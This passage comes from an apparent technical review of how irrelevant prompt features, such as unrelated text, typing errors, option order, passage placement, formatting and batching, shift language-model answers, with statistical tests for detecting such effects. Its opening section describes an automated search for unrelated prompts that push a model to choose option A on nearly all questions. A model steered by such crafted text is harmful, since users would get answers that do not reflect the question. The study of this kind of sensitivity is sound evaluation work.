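Zhang and colleagues chose their irrelevant text at random, but Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Prompts*, searched for unrelated instructions that would have a particular effect. One model wrote 24 candidate prompts on topics such as tone, ritual or persona, and a filter rejected any that mentioned the task. The researchers tested the rest, kept the best five, and had the model write 24 variations on them. They repeated this for three rounds and chose the final prompt using questions they had set aside.

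The search could greatly improve accuracy. For Qwen3.5-27B, the resulting prompts averaged 73.2% over seven tests, compared with 60.1% for the best general-purpose reasoning prompt and 68.0% for PromptWizard, a program that tailors prompts to each test. The prompts generally worked poorly on other models and tests, much as random text affects different questions in different models.

Other prompts made models choose option A. Qwen3.5-27B did so on 99.7% of GPQA questions, compared with 92.2% when given the direct command "Always pick the first answer". But these prompts were not entirely irrelevant, because Batorski and colleagues had asked for themes of primacy, and a story about being first may be a hint to pick the first answer. When they used gibberish instead, the share fell to 56.7%.

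Gibberish did work for accuracy. Qwen3.5-27B scored 55.2% on GPQA with gibberish prompts and 54.4% with meaningful ones. This is better evidence that irrelevant text can steer a model, although the gibberish prompts still contained some English to specify the answer format. The researchers selected the most effective prompts, so the results show how strong the effect of irrelevant text can be, not how strong it is for an average unrelated page. The largest model they tested had 27 billion parameters, and larger models may behave differently.

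### Typing errors and filler words

Irrelevant changes can also occur within the question itself. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered 10% of the words in a prompt, either by replacing a letter with one next to it on the keyboard or by swapping two adjacent characters. In another condition, they added filler such as "um" and "you know".

Filler had little effect on accuracy, but typing errors lowered it considerably. Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on PIQA, a test about everyday physical tasks, was 89.2% with clean text, 88.4% with filler, 72.5% with wrong keys and 72.1% with swapped characters. On GSM8K, it was 84.5% with clean text, 84.0% with filler, 70.6% with wrong keys and 56.9% with swapped characters.

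Some of the loss on GSM8K comes from swaps that change the problem itself. If a swap turns 14 into 41, for example, the original answer is no longer correct. In a sample of 237 answers that were right with clean text, 77% became wrong when a swap affected a number, compared with 33% when it did not. PIQA depends less on exact numbers, so the loss there is clearer evidence of coupling to something irrelevant.

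Zhu and colleagues also used Shi and colleagues' distracting sentences. Swapping characters in the relevant part of a problem lowered accuracy by 21.0 points, while swapping them in an irrelevant sentence of the same length lowered it by 2.5 points, which could be due to chance.

Typing errors from wrong keys lowered GPT-5.4's average accuracy by 9.3 points with reasoning off and by 14.7 points with reasoning at high effort. This is the opposite of the pattern Zhang and colleagues found with irrelevant text, though the GPT-5.4 figures come from a much smaller sample than the main results. Perhaps a misread word has more chances to cause mistakes in a long chain of reasoning.

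### Which explanations have causal evidence?

One explanation is that models copy from their prompts. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) reports that any token in the prompt becomes more likely to appear in the answer, an effect called contextual entrainment. For example, putting the word "Promotion" before a question about the colour of mangoes makes "Promotion" a more likely answer. Switching off certain attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens, drastically weakened the effect, which is evidence that those heads help cause it. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that copying extends to whole sentences and affects the opinions a model expresses as well as its factual answers. Researchers are still working out which of these heads act on many kinds of factual question and which act on only a few, a question that *From Relation-Specific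 Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) examines.

Copying may explain why an unrelated page about Ottawa leads a model to answer "Ottawa". But Zhang and colleagues point out that copying can't fully explain the effect of pseudo-words, because random strings have almost nothing in common with the questions or answers.

Zhu and colleagues propose that typing errors divert a model's attention because a misspelt word splits into unusual tokens, which receive more than their share of it. To test this, they ran problems with typing errors through four models while replacing some internal values with those from the correctly typed version. Restoring only the attention made accuracy significantly worse in three models. Restoring only the content of the tokens significantly improved it in one. Restoring both recovered between 45% and 71% of the lost accuracy in three models. Diverted attention is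 therefore at most part of the explanation, even for typing errors. The experiment did not test irrelevant text placed before a question.

Du and colleagues' masking experiment gives causal evidence that shifts in position lower accuracy, because it changed only the distance between the facts and the question. But accuracy also fell when they put the spaces before both, and distance can't explain that because it stayed the same. Nor can it explain why even ten tokens of pseudo-words had an effect when Zhang and colleagues put them before the entire question.

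Rodionov and colleagues suspect that irrelevant text makes the input unlike anything in the model's training, which disrupts behaviours such as checking an answer. Their experiments show that the text causes the model to stop checking, but they don't show that unfamiliarity is the reason. Training on similar inputs restored the length of the reasoning more fully than its accuracy, so unfamiliarity is probably not the whole cause.

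Zhu and colleagues offer some indirect support for it. Errors typical of scanned documents broke words into more fragments than swapped characters did, but the fragments were more familiar. Llama-3.3-70B scored 95% on GSM8K with clean text, 91% with scanning errors and 79% with swapped characters. The test used only 100 problems, and the swaps may also have changed more of the numbers in them.

*Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* (2025) has a different explanation for why meaningless text sometimes helps. It reports that long runs of repeated punctuation before a question improve reasoning by changing the activity pattern in the model's first layer. Making a similar change directly, without the punctuation, also improved performance. This shows that such a change can help, but not that it caused the gains Zhang and colleagues saw with pseudo-words. Nobody seems to have used interventions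 to test why pseudo-words improve some answers and spoil others in the same model.

### Do flips matter if the average is stable?

Changes to individual answers that cancel each other out do no harm to someone who needs only a stable average. Many of the affected answers were also already uncertain, so a careful user would not have relied on a single sample.

The flips matter to someone who has tested a particular question. Suppose a hospital finds that a model answers a question about a drug dose correctly 90% of the time, but the rate falls to 40% when the hospital installs the model in a program that adds unrelated notes to the prompt. Better answers to other questions would not help a patient who needs that drug.

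Asking several times would not solve the problem either. If the hospital took the majority of five independent answers, it would be right 99% of the time without the notes but only 32% with them. A 50-point fall in single-answer accuracy is extreme for GPT-5.5, but slightly smaller than the average loss in Mistral Large 3's worst tenth of questions on GPQA.

Flips can also matter in tasks with several steps. Zhang and colleagues warn that one wrong step may trigger an irreversible action or mislead later steps. If a task has two independent steps that each succeed 70% of the time, both succeed 49% of the time. If irrelevant text changes the rates to 100% and 40%, the average is still 70%, but both steps succeed only 40% of the time. A change from 100% and 40% to 70% each would make the task more likely to succeed, so the average can't show whether irrelevant text helps or harms the task as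 a whole. Zhang and colleagues tested only single questions and leave the effect on longer tasks to future work.

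## Do order and formatting change a model's answers?

Even a prompt with no irrelevant text has irrelevant features, such as the order and layout of its content. Researchers have varied the order of answer options, whether a question comes before or after the passage it refers to, where a relevant passage appears in a long text, and formatting details such as separators and capital letters.

### The order of answer options

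Suppose the student's physics question offers 2, 4, 6 and 8 m/s as options A to D, and the model answers C, which is 6 m/s. The student then moves the last option to the top, making the list 8, 2, 4, 6. If the model now answers D, it has stayed with 6 m/s, but if it answers C again, it has switched to 4 m/s.

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka found in 2024 that reordering the options in multiple-choice questions changed models' scores substantially. Newer models still have this problem. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, gave four models 1,140 questions from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, and 1,172 school science questions from ARC-Challenge. They asked each question once for every rotation of its options, so that each option appeared once under each letter. They counted a question as a flip if the model did not choose the same option every time. The table gives percentages.

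| Model | Accuracy, MMLU | Flips, MMLU | Accuracy, ARC | Flips, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8 | 20.3 | 95.8 | 6.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5 | 22.5 | 94.5 | 8.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.3 | 31.2 | 89.4 | 14.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.1 | 54.7 | 77.2 | 30.0 |

None of these is a flagship model. One different answer out of four counts as a flip, so comparing only two orders would give lower rates. Server load may also have caused some flips, since Hanna and Feng used online services. But load alone changed only 2.5% of final answers in Xin and colleagues' test, so order probably explains most of the flips.

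As with rounding, order matters most when the model's two leading options have similar probabilities. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) tested 41 open models on 12 benchmarks and found that answers flipped most often on such questions. More accurate models flipped less (rank correlation −0.95).

Reordering the options changes a model's answer more often when the list is longer. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) compares answers under the original order and one shuffled order. On one test, the share of answers that changed rose from 4.7% with 2 options to 17.0% with 20. Even with 20 options, the model usually gave nearly all the probability to three of them, so the order mostly affected which of those few it chose.

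### Flips and favourite letters

A model can flip often without strongly favouring any letter. Suppose two models each answer 100 four-option questions in all four rotations. The first flips on 40 questions, and on those it picks A 40% of the time and B, C and D 20% each. The second flips on only 8, but picks A every time on those.

When a model's answer to a question does not flip, its choices are spread evenly across the four letters, because the chosen option appears once under each. Overall, both models therefore choose A 31% of the time and each other letter 23%. Judged by letter counts alone, the two models would look equally biased, although the first model's answers flip on five times as many questions.

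Ok, Park and Lee show that this is a general identity:

$$\text{std}(f) = F \times \text{std}(g)$$

Here $F$ is the flip rate, $f$ is each letter's share of all answers, and $g$ is each letter's share of the answers to questions that flip. The standard deviation, std, measures how uneven the shares are. In the example, $\mathrm{std}(f)$ is 0.40 × 0.087 for the first model and 0.08 × 0.433 for the second, both about 0.035.

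A remedy can make a model's accuracy depend much less on which letter holds the correct answer, yet barely change its flip rate. When Hanna and Feng told Llama-3.1-8B to reason before answering, the standard deviation of its accuracy across letters fell from 5.6 points to 0.8, but its flip rate on MMLU fell only from 54.7% to 53.3%. GPT-4.1 mini benefited more, with accuracy rising by 7.3 points and flips falling by 7.2.

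### An extreme result from a medical model

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, report much larger effects in MedGemma, Google's medical model. They reordered the answer options in four ways on 4,183 questions from Indian medical entrance examinations. On average, this changed the model's answer in 59.1% of cases. Moving every option by one place lowered accuracy from 47.6% to 20.2%.

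The paper covers the 4-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of MedGemma, but the 47.6% baseline is for the smaller one, so the reordering test seems to cover only that version. A result from one small, specialised model is weak evidence about larger general models, or about medical work without a list of options to choose from.

The result also conflicts with another test in the same paper. Sadanandan and Behzadan asked 1,000 of the questions in four different orders and took a majority vote. Average accuracy in a single order was 45.1%, with a standard deviation of 1.7 points. The standard deviation could hardly be that small if most reorderings lowered the model's accuracy by 20 points or more.

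One possible cause is that the scoring program kept using the original answer letters after the options were reordered. It would then mark a model wrong for sticking with the correct option under its new letter, which could push accuracy below the 25% expected from guessing. Swapping only the wrong options would not cause this error, because the correct option keeps its letter. In the paper's table, accuracy is unchanged at 47.6% after that swap, although the text reports a loss of 8.9 points.

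Some of the sensitivity is real. In one example, the model answered B in both orders, even though the correct option had moved from B to A. But the 59.1% figure needs an independent check before anyone relies on it.

### The question before or after the passage

Suppose a prompt contains the sentence "The café closed at noon because a pipe had burst" and the question "Why did the café close?", with illness, a burst pipe, a holiday and a power cut as options. The correct answer is a burst pipe whether the sentence comes before the question or after the options.

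In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) gave four reading tests to 21 open models of up to 9 billion parameters, putting the passage either first or last in the prompt. Average accuracy was 69.3% with the passage first and 54.5% with it last, about the same as with no passage at all.

Ok and Lee tested three explanations. The first was that the models were unfamiliar with prompts that put the passage last, but giving them five worked examples raised accuracy by only 3.1 points. The second was that the models forgot the options while reading the passage, but they repeated 94.7% of the options exactly with the passage last and 93.5% with it first.

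The explanation they favour is causal attention, the rule that each token can draw only on the tokens before it. Let $C$ be the passage, $Q$ the question, $O$ the options and $h_O$ the model's internal representation of the options. Then

$$h_O = f(C, Q, O) \text{ with the passage first, but } h_O = f(Q, O) \text{ with the passage last.}$$

When the passage comes after the options, the model represents the option "a burst pipe" in the same way whatever happened at the café. The final position, where the model picks its answer, can draw on both the passage and the options, but it must match them in a single step, using representations of the options formed without the passage.

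To test this explanation, Ok and Lee changed what the options could draw on.

| Arrangement | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Passage first | 69.3 |
| Passage first, options blocked from attending to it | 42.5 |
| Passage last | 54.5 |
| Passage last, option representations copied from the passage-first run | 60.5 |
| Passage last, options repeated after it | 62.8 |

All three changes moved accuracy in the predicted direction on average, but the blocking test is less convincing because blocking must have done more than hide the passage from the options. That alone should have lowered accuracy to about 54.5%, but Qwen2.5-3B fell to roughly the level of guessing on all four tests, including a science test on which it scored 93% with the passage last. Copying the representations lowered accuracy in 6 of the 21 models, including four of the six Llama models.

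Comparisons between types of model also support this explanation. Ok and Lee found no accuracy gap between the two orders in BERT and similar models, whose tokens can draw on text in both directions, but these models scored close to chance in either order and so had little accuracy to lose. The Flan-T5 models also process the prompt in both directions. They did much better than chance, and their average gap was only 2.3 points. FalconMamba-7B, which has no attention but processes text strictly from left to right, had a gap of 18.5 points. The cause may therefore be left-to-right processing in general, of which causal attention is one form.

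Putting the question first lets a model with causal attention use the question as it processes the passage, but the results show that this advantage is too small to make up for the loss. The question-first order also did worse in a test without answer options, where ten models wrote short answers based on five retrieved passages. They scored 15.1 points higher on a measure of word overlap when the question came after the passages.

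Gemini 3 Flash, a larger commercial model, had the same weakness. With built-in reasoning off, it scored 87.4% when the passage came first and 75.5% when the passage came last. Asking it to think step by step cut the gap from 11.8 points to 2.0. Causal attention can explain the smaller gap too, since the model writes its reasoning after the whole prompt and can draw on all of it.

This effect is separate from a preference for certain letters, because the options keep their letters when the passage moves. The two may still interact. The gap was 22.4 points when the correct answer was A but only 9.9 when it was D, which Ok and Lee attribute to D being nearest to the passage. Causal attention cannot explain that difference, since none of the four options can attend to a passage that comes after them. A tendency to guess D when the passage doesn't help would produce the same pattern.

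### The place of a passage in a long text

Suppose a lawyer gives a model 20 letters and asks for the notice period, which only one of them mentions. The answer should not depend on where that letter appears. A clean test moves that letter and changes nothing else. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu and colleagues, 2024), the best-known work on this problem, found that models often fail to use information in the middle of a long prompt. According to Sadanandan and Behzadan, later research found a pronounced effect of this kind in medical question answering with retrieved documents.

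It is less clear how much of this weakness remains in newer models. The models Ok and Lee tested could repeat options from the middle of a prompt, but the passages averaged at most a few hundred words. Their five-passage test moved only the question, so it does not measure this effect. Du and colleagues' masking experiment showed that distance alone can lower accuracy, but it used small models from 2024.

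Cutting a text doesn't isolate the effect of a passage's position, because it also removes content. Sadanandan and Behzadan gave MedGemma-4B halves of medical abstracts. It answered 44.5% of questions correctly from one half, 13.8% from the other, and 45.8% from the whole abstract. They conclude that the model depends on the beginning, but in their table they describe the more useful half as the last half of the words. The model also answered more questions correctly from the sentences with the conclusions alone (41.9%) than from those with the background alone (28.9%). The better half probably helped because it contained the findings, regardless of its position.

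### Separators, capitals and layout

The student could write the options on separate lines, as in "A. 2 m/s", or on one line separated by commas, as in "(a) 2 m/s". Sclar and colleagues (2024) found that changing punctuation, spacing and layout could alter a model's performance considerably.

Formatting details often have only small effects on recent models. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) varies separators, brackets and labels for seven models that answer questions about images. Across 16 layouts with different brackets and labels, Gemma-3's accuracy stayed between 76.6% and 78.1%. Changing the labels from capital to lowercase letters, each followed by a dot, raised it from 76.7% to 77.5%. *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (2026) reports no notable difference between separating list items with commas, semicolons or vertical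 bars.

*Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) found slightly larger differences when varying the markup that divides a prompt into segments. The best and worst of five formats differed by 2.6 points for Gemma 4 31B and 3.7 points for Qwen 3.6 27B.

Larger format changes can have much larger effects. *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) compares raw text with each model's native chat format, which uses special markers to show who is speaking. On one test, the native format raised Gemma 4 31B's accuracy from 70.3% to 99.7%, but not every model improved. These markers are arguably relevant context, since they indicate that the model has a question to answer.

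The wording of structured data affects answers more clearly. *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026) describes an experiment in which Fatemi and colleagues gave a model the same graph (a network of points and links) in different textual forms. Accuracy varied by 4.8 to 61.8 points, depending on the task.

### How much of the effect comes from scoring?

Suppose the student's model replies "I choose 6 m/s", but the scoring program accepts only the letter C, so it marks a correct answer wrong. If another layout leads the model to reply "C", accuracy seems to improve, although the model chose the same option both times.

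Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that such errors account for much of the reported sensitivity to prompts. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each benchmark. On ARC-Challenge, conventional scoring, which compared the probabilities Gemma-2 gave to the possible answers, produced accuracies from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another model judged whether the written answers were correct, the standard deviation was 0.5 points.

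Better scoring also made rankings more consistent. The average correlation between the rankings of four open models under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. Results improved for older models too, with the standard deviation for Llama-2 falling from 14.1 points to 1.8. A well-designed scoring program for mathematics gave similarly stable results without a model as judge.

Individual answers were less stable than these averages. Hua and colleagues had people check the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates, using one model per benchmark. For 73% of the questions, the model was right under every template or wrong under every template, which Hua and colleagues take as evidence that templates have minimal impact. Correctness changed at least once for the other 27%, and the share was 48% on GPQA-Diamond. A question counted as changed even if only one of the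 12 templates gave a different result, so the chance of a change between any two templates would be lower.

*Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) gives further evidence that scoring is not the whole explanation. In its tests, some formats raised accuracy even when the scoring program could already read nearly all the answers.

Hua and colleagues did not test option order, and their objection is weaker for option order. Hanna and Feng used the same format in every rotation and could score nearly all the answers to their ordinary multiple-choice prompts, so unreadable answers cannot explain most of the changes in answers.

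Scoring the probabilities a model gives to the answer letters is sometimes better than scoring its written answer. When Sadanandan and Behzadan used the probabilities of the four letters, MedGemma-4B's accuracy rose from 47.6% to 51.8%, and its excess use of some letters almost disappeared. Their program had been able to read more than 97.5% of the written answers, so reading errors cannot explain the whole difference.

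### When a model judges two answers

Developers often ask a model which of two answers is better. If the model picks the answer shown first, and again picks the one shown first after the two are swapped, its verdict depends on their order rather than their content.

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges, including leading models available in April 2026. They showed each pair of answers in both orders, so a judge with no preference for a position should choose the first answer half the time. On MT-Bench, a set of paired answers to general questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate differed from half by 0.2 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.6's by 0.4. The difference was 8.3 points for GPT-5.4, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B.

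Opposite flips can cancel out here too, so a judge with no overall preference may still change many verdicts. Norman and colleagues therefore also measured how often 16 of the judges changed their verdict when the two answers swapped positions. The median flip rate was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder test in which one answer is objectively correct. They cite earlier studies with rates of 25% to 50%. In their own tests, they turned off built-in reasoning in the models that had it, so those judges may behave differently in normal use.

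Asking the same question again does not reveal position bias, because a judge that always chose the first answer would give the same verdict every time. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988 out of 1 for agreement with its own earlier verdicts, yet it had one of the strongest position preferences.

Small models can be much worse than the median. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), swapping the order of the two answers produced inconsistent verdicts in 25.3% of 1,120 comparisons for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 76.2% for Llama 3 8B. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review of earlier work, the bias is strongest when the two answers are close in quality.

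A judge's preference for one position can be weak on one task and strong on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 4.1 points from half on MT-Bench. But *BayesJudge* (2026) reports 908 comparisons on SummEval, a test of summaries, in which the order affected Haiku's verdict. Haiku chose the second summary in both orders in 794 of them and the first in only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 such cases, with 68 for the second summary and 38 for the first. A developer who used Haiku to compare summaries and always put the new system's summary second could therefore see an improvement that did not exist.

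## How can such a dependence be detected?

To test whether batch size changes a model's answers to physics questions, an engineer should send the same prompts at two batch sizes and change nothing else. Otherwise, differences in what users ask could affect the result.

### Designing the test

The engineer first has to name the irrelevant feature precisely enough to control it, for example "batches of 32 instead of 1, on the same GPU with the same software". "Load" is too vague, because it covers several features that can change separately.

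She then decides what counts as the same behaviour, which determines what she must compare. If she needs bit-identical logits, a single differing bit shows a failure. If she needs equal distributions, she must sample each prompt many times in both conditions. If she needs only equal averages, one answer per prompt in each condition may suffice, provided she has enough prompts.

The order of the runs matters too. If a tester ran all the single requests on Monday and all the batches on Tuesday, the effect of a software update on Monday night would look like an effect of batch size. Tossing a coin for each prompt to decide which condition comes first spreads such changes over both conditions. She should also run each prompt at least twice in each condition, to see how often the result changes when she has changed nothing. When she compares the conditions, she should count changes from right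 to wrong separately from changes from wrong to right.

Finally, she has to check that the conditions differed. Server logs should show whether requests sent at the same moment shared a batch, which Kadadekar usually could not confirm in the test involving other users' jailbreaks.

This invariance test is a form of metamorphic testing, in which software engineers check a relation between a program's outputs. A programmer who doesn't know the sine of 1.3 can still check that a sine function gives the same value for 1.3 and for π − 1.3. Here the relation is that the model gives the same answer in a batch of 1 and in a batch of 32. The engineer needs an answer key only to tell whether a changed answer is better or worse. A model that gives the same wrong answer in both conditions passes the test.

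### McNemar's exact test

Suppose the engineer runs 1,000 questions once in each condition and gets these counts.

| | Right in a batch of 32 | Wrong in a batch of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Right alone | 700 | 12 |
| Wrong alone | 3 | 285 |

Accuracy falls from 71.2% to 70.3%. Treating the two scores as coming from separate sets of questions would give the 0.9-point difference a standard error of about 2 points, so it would look like noise.

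McNemar's test, published in 1947, ignores the 985 questions with the same result in both conditions and uses only the 15 flips. If batch size has no effect on average accuracy, each flip is equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a fair coin. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 is then

$$p = 2\sum_{k=12}^{15}\binom{15}{k}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{15} = 2\times\frac{455+105+15+1}{32{,}768} \approx 0.035$$

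The factor of 2 covers equally uneven splits in the other direction. Since 0.035 is below the usual threshold of 0.05, the engineer has some evidence that batching lowers average accuracy.

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends a one-sided version for checking whether a faster way of running a model has damaged it. This version leaves out the factor of 2, which gives about 0.018 here. It is fair only if the engineer decided before seeing the data that she would look only for losses.

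They also calculate how much pairing the runs reduces the standard error. When the two averages are equal, the difference in measured accuracy has a variance of $p_{\text{flip}}/N$, where $p_{\text{flip}}$ is the share of questions that flip and $N$ is the number of questions. For a model that is right half the time and flips on 10% of questions, treating the runs as independent would overstate the standard error by a factor of about 2.2. In one test, they lowered the precision of Llama-3.1-8B's key-value cache and attention calculation. Average accuracy fell by only 0.79 points, but the paired test gave a p-value of about 0.00002.

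### When opposite flips cancel

If 12 answers changed from right to wrong and 12 from wrong to right, McNemar's test would give a p-value of 1 and no sign of an average effect, even though 24 results had changed.

Whether those 24 flips show coupling depends on how many results change when the engineer repeats a run in the same condition. Under greedy decoding, two runs at batch size 1 may agree on every question, and then even a few flips between conditions are good evidence of coupling. If those runs already disagree on about 24 questions, 24 flips between conditions are unremarkable. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* proposed flips as a measure of damage to a model, and Kübler and colleagues object that flips also occur when nobody has modified the model.

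With sampling, there is a simple relation between the two kinds of disagreement. Suppose the model answers a question correctly with probability $p$ alone and $q$ in a batch. Two independent answers, one from each condition, differ in correctness with probability $p(1-q)+q(1-p)$. Two answers from the same condition differ with probability $2p(1-p)$ or $2q(1-q)$. Subtracting the average of these two from the first gives

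$$p(1-q)+q(1-p)-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[2p(1-p)+2q(1-q)\right]=(p-q)^2$$

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time when it processes a request alone and 50% of the time when it processes the request in a batch. Two answers from different conditions then disagree 50% of the time, while two answers from the same condition disagree 34% of the time on average. The gap of 16 percentage points is the square of the difference in accuracy (0.4² = 0.16). A 5-point difference in accuracy would add only 0.25 percentage points of disagreement, so small changes are very hard to see by comparing single pairs of answers.

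More repeats make a dependence easier to detect. The engineer could run each question ten times in each condition, square the difference between each question's two success rates and add up the squares. She would then shuffle each question's 20 results between the two conditions and recalculate the total, repeating this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a total at least as large as the original. Shuffling estimates the noise floor, as the bootstrap did for Zhang and colleagues. She should not enter the repeats into McNemar's test as if they were separate questions, because ten answers to one question give little information about the others.

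### How many prompts are enough?

Rare flips require many prompts. If each prompt flips independently with probability $r$, the chance of seeing at least one flip in $N$ prompts is $1-(1-r)^N$. For a 95% chance,

$$N = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-r)}$$

At Kadadekar's corrected flip rate of 0.16%, a test needs about 1,870 prompts to have a 95% chance of showing at least one flip. A test with 500 prompts would show none 45% of the time.

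One flip can't show whether batching does more harm than good. Even if every flip goes the same way, a two-sided McNemar's test gives a p-value below 0.05 only with at least six flips. At a flip rate of 0.16%, the engineer would need about 3,750 prompts to expect six.

A test takes less compute if it concentrates on prompts whose answers are likely to flip between the two runs. Kübler and colleagues show that removing questions on which the runs agree does not change the signal-to-noise ratio. By predicting which questions would not flip, they cut MMLU-Pro, a large benchmark, by almost half and kept most of the flips. The flip rate on the selected questions does not represent ordinary traffic, so the engineer would need a random sample of prompts to estimate how many users are affected.

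### Showing that an effect is absent

A test that finds no significant effect may simply be too small. Its minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that it would find with a chosen probability, often 80%. From the power formula that Kübler and colleagues use, the minimum detectable loss of accuracy for a one-sided test at the 5% level is approximately

$$\delta_{\min} \approx (1.64+0.84)\sqrt{\frac{p_{\text{flip}}}{N}}$$

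With 1,000 prompts and a flip rate of 10%, the minimum detectable loss is 2.5 points. If the true loss were 2 points, the test would miss it more than a third of the time. With a flip rate of 2%, the minimum detectable loss is 1.1 points.

An equivalence test is a better way to show that an effect is negligible. The engineer chooses a margin in advance, say 1 point, and assumes that the true difference is at least that large until the data rule it out. In the usual version, she concludes that the two conditions are equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −1 and +1 points. For 12 flips each way in 1,000 prompts, the interval runs from about −0.8 to +0.8 points. She can therefore conclude that the averages are equivalent within a margin of 1 point, but not within half a point.

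The averages can be equivalent even when 24 answers have changed. To make a claim about individual answers, she needs an upper limit on the flip rate. If she sees no flips in $N$ prompts, the 95% upper limit is about $3/N$, or 0.3% for 1,000 prompts.

The margin also has to be small enough that the difference could exceed it. Kadadekar, who does not claim strict equivalence, reports that average flip rates for models with different types of safety training varied by only 0.28 points, "well inside" a margin of 3 points. But no model in that study had a flip rate above 2.39%, so the averages could not have differed by 3 points however the models were grouped.

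### Replaying requests

An operator can control the batch size directly. If the server logs each request with its batch size, prompt chunks, cache state, GPU and software version, the operator can replay the request alone and in batches of fixed sizes, then compare the logits up to the first token that differs. After that token, the model is continuing different texts, so differences in the logits no longer isolate the effect of the batch.

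To check a whole answer, she can give the recorded answer back to the model as input and calculate the logits at every position in one pass. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, turn this into a test that works with sampling. It relies on how common serving programs draw a token. They give each token $i$ a random number $g_i$ and choose

$$t = \arg\max_i\,(\ell_i + T g_i)$$

where $\ell_i$ is the logit and $T$ the temperature. With random numbers from a particular distribution, the Gumbel distribution, this is equivalent to sampling from the softmax probabilities. If the server and the checker use the same random seed, they get the same random numbers, so the checker can work out which token the server should have chosen.

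Suppose the checker's highest total is 21.40. If the token the server chose has a total of 21.38, rounding could easily explain the difference. If its total is 15.40, something else has probably gone wrong. The test averages these differences over many tokens, because more than 98% of tokens usually match exactly.

With false alarms held to 1%, Karvonen and colleagues' test detected 4-bit quantization almost perfectly from 300 tokens. Detecting an 8-bit key-value cache typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. Another method, which compares compressed copies of the model's internal activations, needed only two tokens to detect 4-bit quantization, but the server has to record and send those copies.

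They also simulated a faulty sampler that ignored the logits for 1% of tokens and picked at random from the most probable ones. The test detected this fault on Llama-3.1-8B. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, when different types of GPU were accepted as normal, the average gap did not reveal a fault that chose between only the top two tokens, or a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. Detection improved with a score that gave more weight to rare, large gaps, and with matching hardware.

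Anyone designing such a test has to decide which differences are harmless, and the Qwen result reflects that choice. Accepting more differences makes small faults harder to find. Karvonen and colleagues count ordinary rounding as harmless, so their test is better suited to detecting a broken sampler or the wrong model than the effect of batch size itself. Rounding can also differ between processing the recorded answer in one pass and generating it token by token. To trace a single rounding difference, an engineer has to reproduce the original batch and generation steps.

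### Monitoring a live service

Replays can't reveal faults in parts of the system they bypass, such as the load balancer. An operator can test those parts by sending fixed probe prompts through the same route as users' requests, as Anthropic promised to do after its 2025 faults.

The operator has to spread the probes across many independent sessions. With the sticky routing that Anthropic described, a thousand probes in one conversation might all test the same server. If a fault affects 0.8% of sessions, the operator needs about 370 independent sessions for a 95% chance of reaching it at least once, and many more to notice that the answers are worse. The probes must also resemble the requests at risk, because a fault that affects only short prompts won't appear in a test of long ones.

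Frequent checks cause frequent false alarms. An operator who tests once an hour at the 5% level can expect about 438 false alarms a year. Sequential change detection avoids this by accumulating evidence over time. One standard method, CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), dates from 1954. Suppose a set of 100 probe questions normally produces 30 errors an hour, and the operator wants to notice a rise to 36. If $e_t$ is the number of errors in hour $t$, the monitoring program calculates

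$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + e_t - 33)$$

and raises an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds 30. At the normal error rate, the sum tends to fall by 3 an hour and stays near zero. After a rise to 36 errors, it grows by about 3 an hour and triggers the alarm after roughly ten hours. If the hourly counts are independent and have a standard deviation of 4.6, false alarms should occur only about once in three years.

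This method works for lasting changes, but a loss of quality that appears every afternoon and disappears every night may never trigger the alarm, because the sum falls back to zero overnight. To find such a loss, the operator can group the probe results by logged batch size and compare the same prompts across groups. Randomly assigning each probe to a lightly or heavily loaded server is better still, because other things may also change with the hour, such as software releases during the working day.

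### Testing a service from outside

A user with only API access, which lets a program send prompts and receive answers, can choose the prompt and when to send it, but not the batch it is processed in. The student from the earlier example could send the same physics questions at 4 a.m. and 2 p.m. for several weeks.

If the true success rate on one question fell from 70% to 65%, a tester would need about 1,370 answers in each condition for an 80% chance of a significant result. Answers collected on the same afternoon are all affected by whatever was happening on the servers that day, so it is safer to treat each day as one observation. If the score were lower in the afternoon on 9 days out of 10, the calculation used in McNemar's test would give a p-value of about 0.02.

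She could use response time as a rough sign of load, but timing the physics answers themselves could mislead her. An answer with less reasoning arrives sooner and may be wrong more often, so response time could correlate with errors even if load had no effect. She could instead time a separate request with a one-token answer just before each question, though network delays would still add noise.

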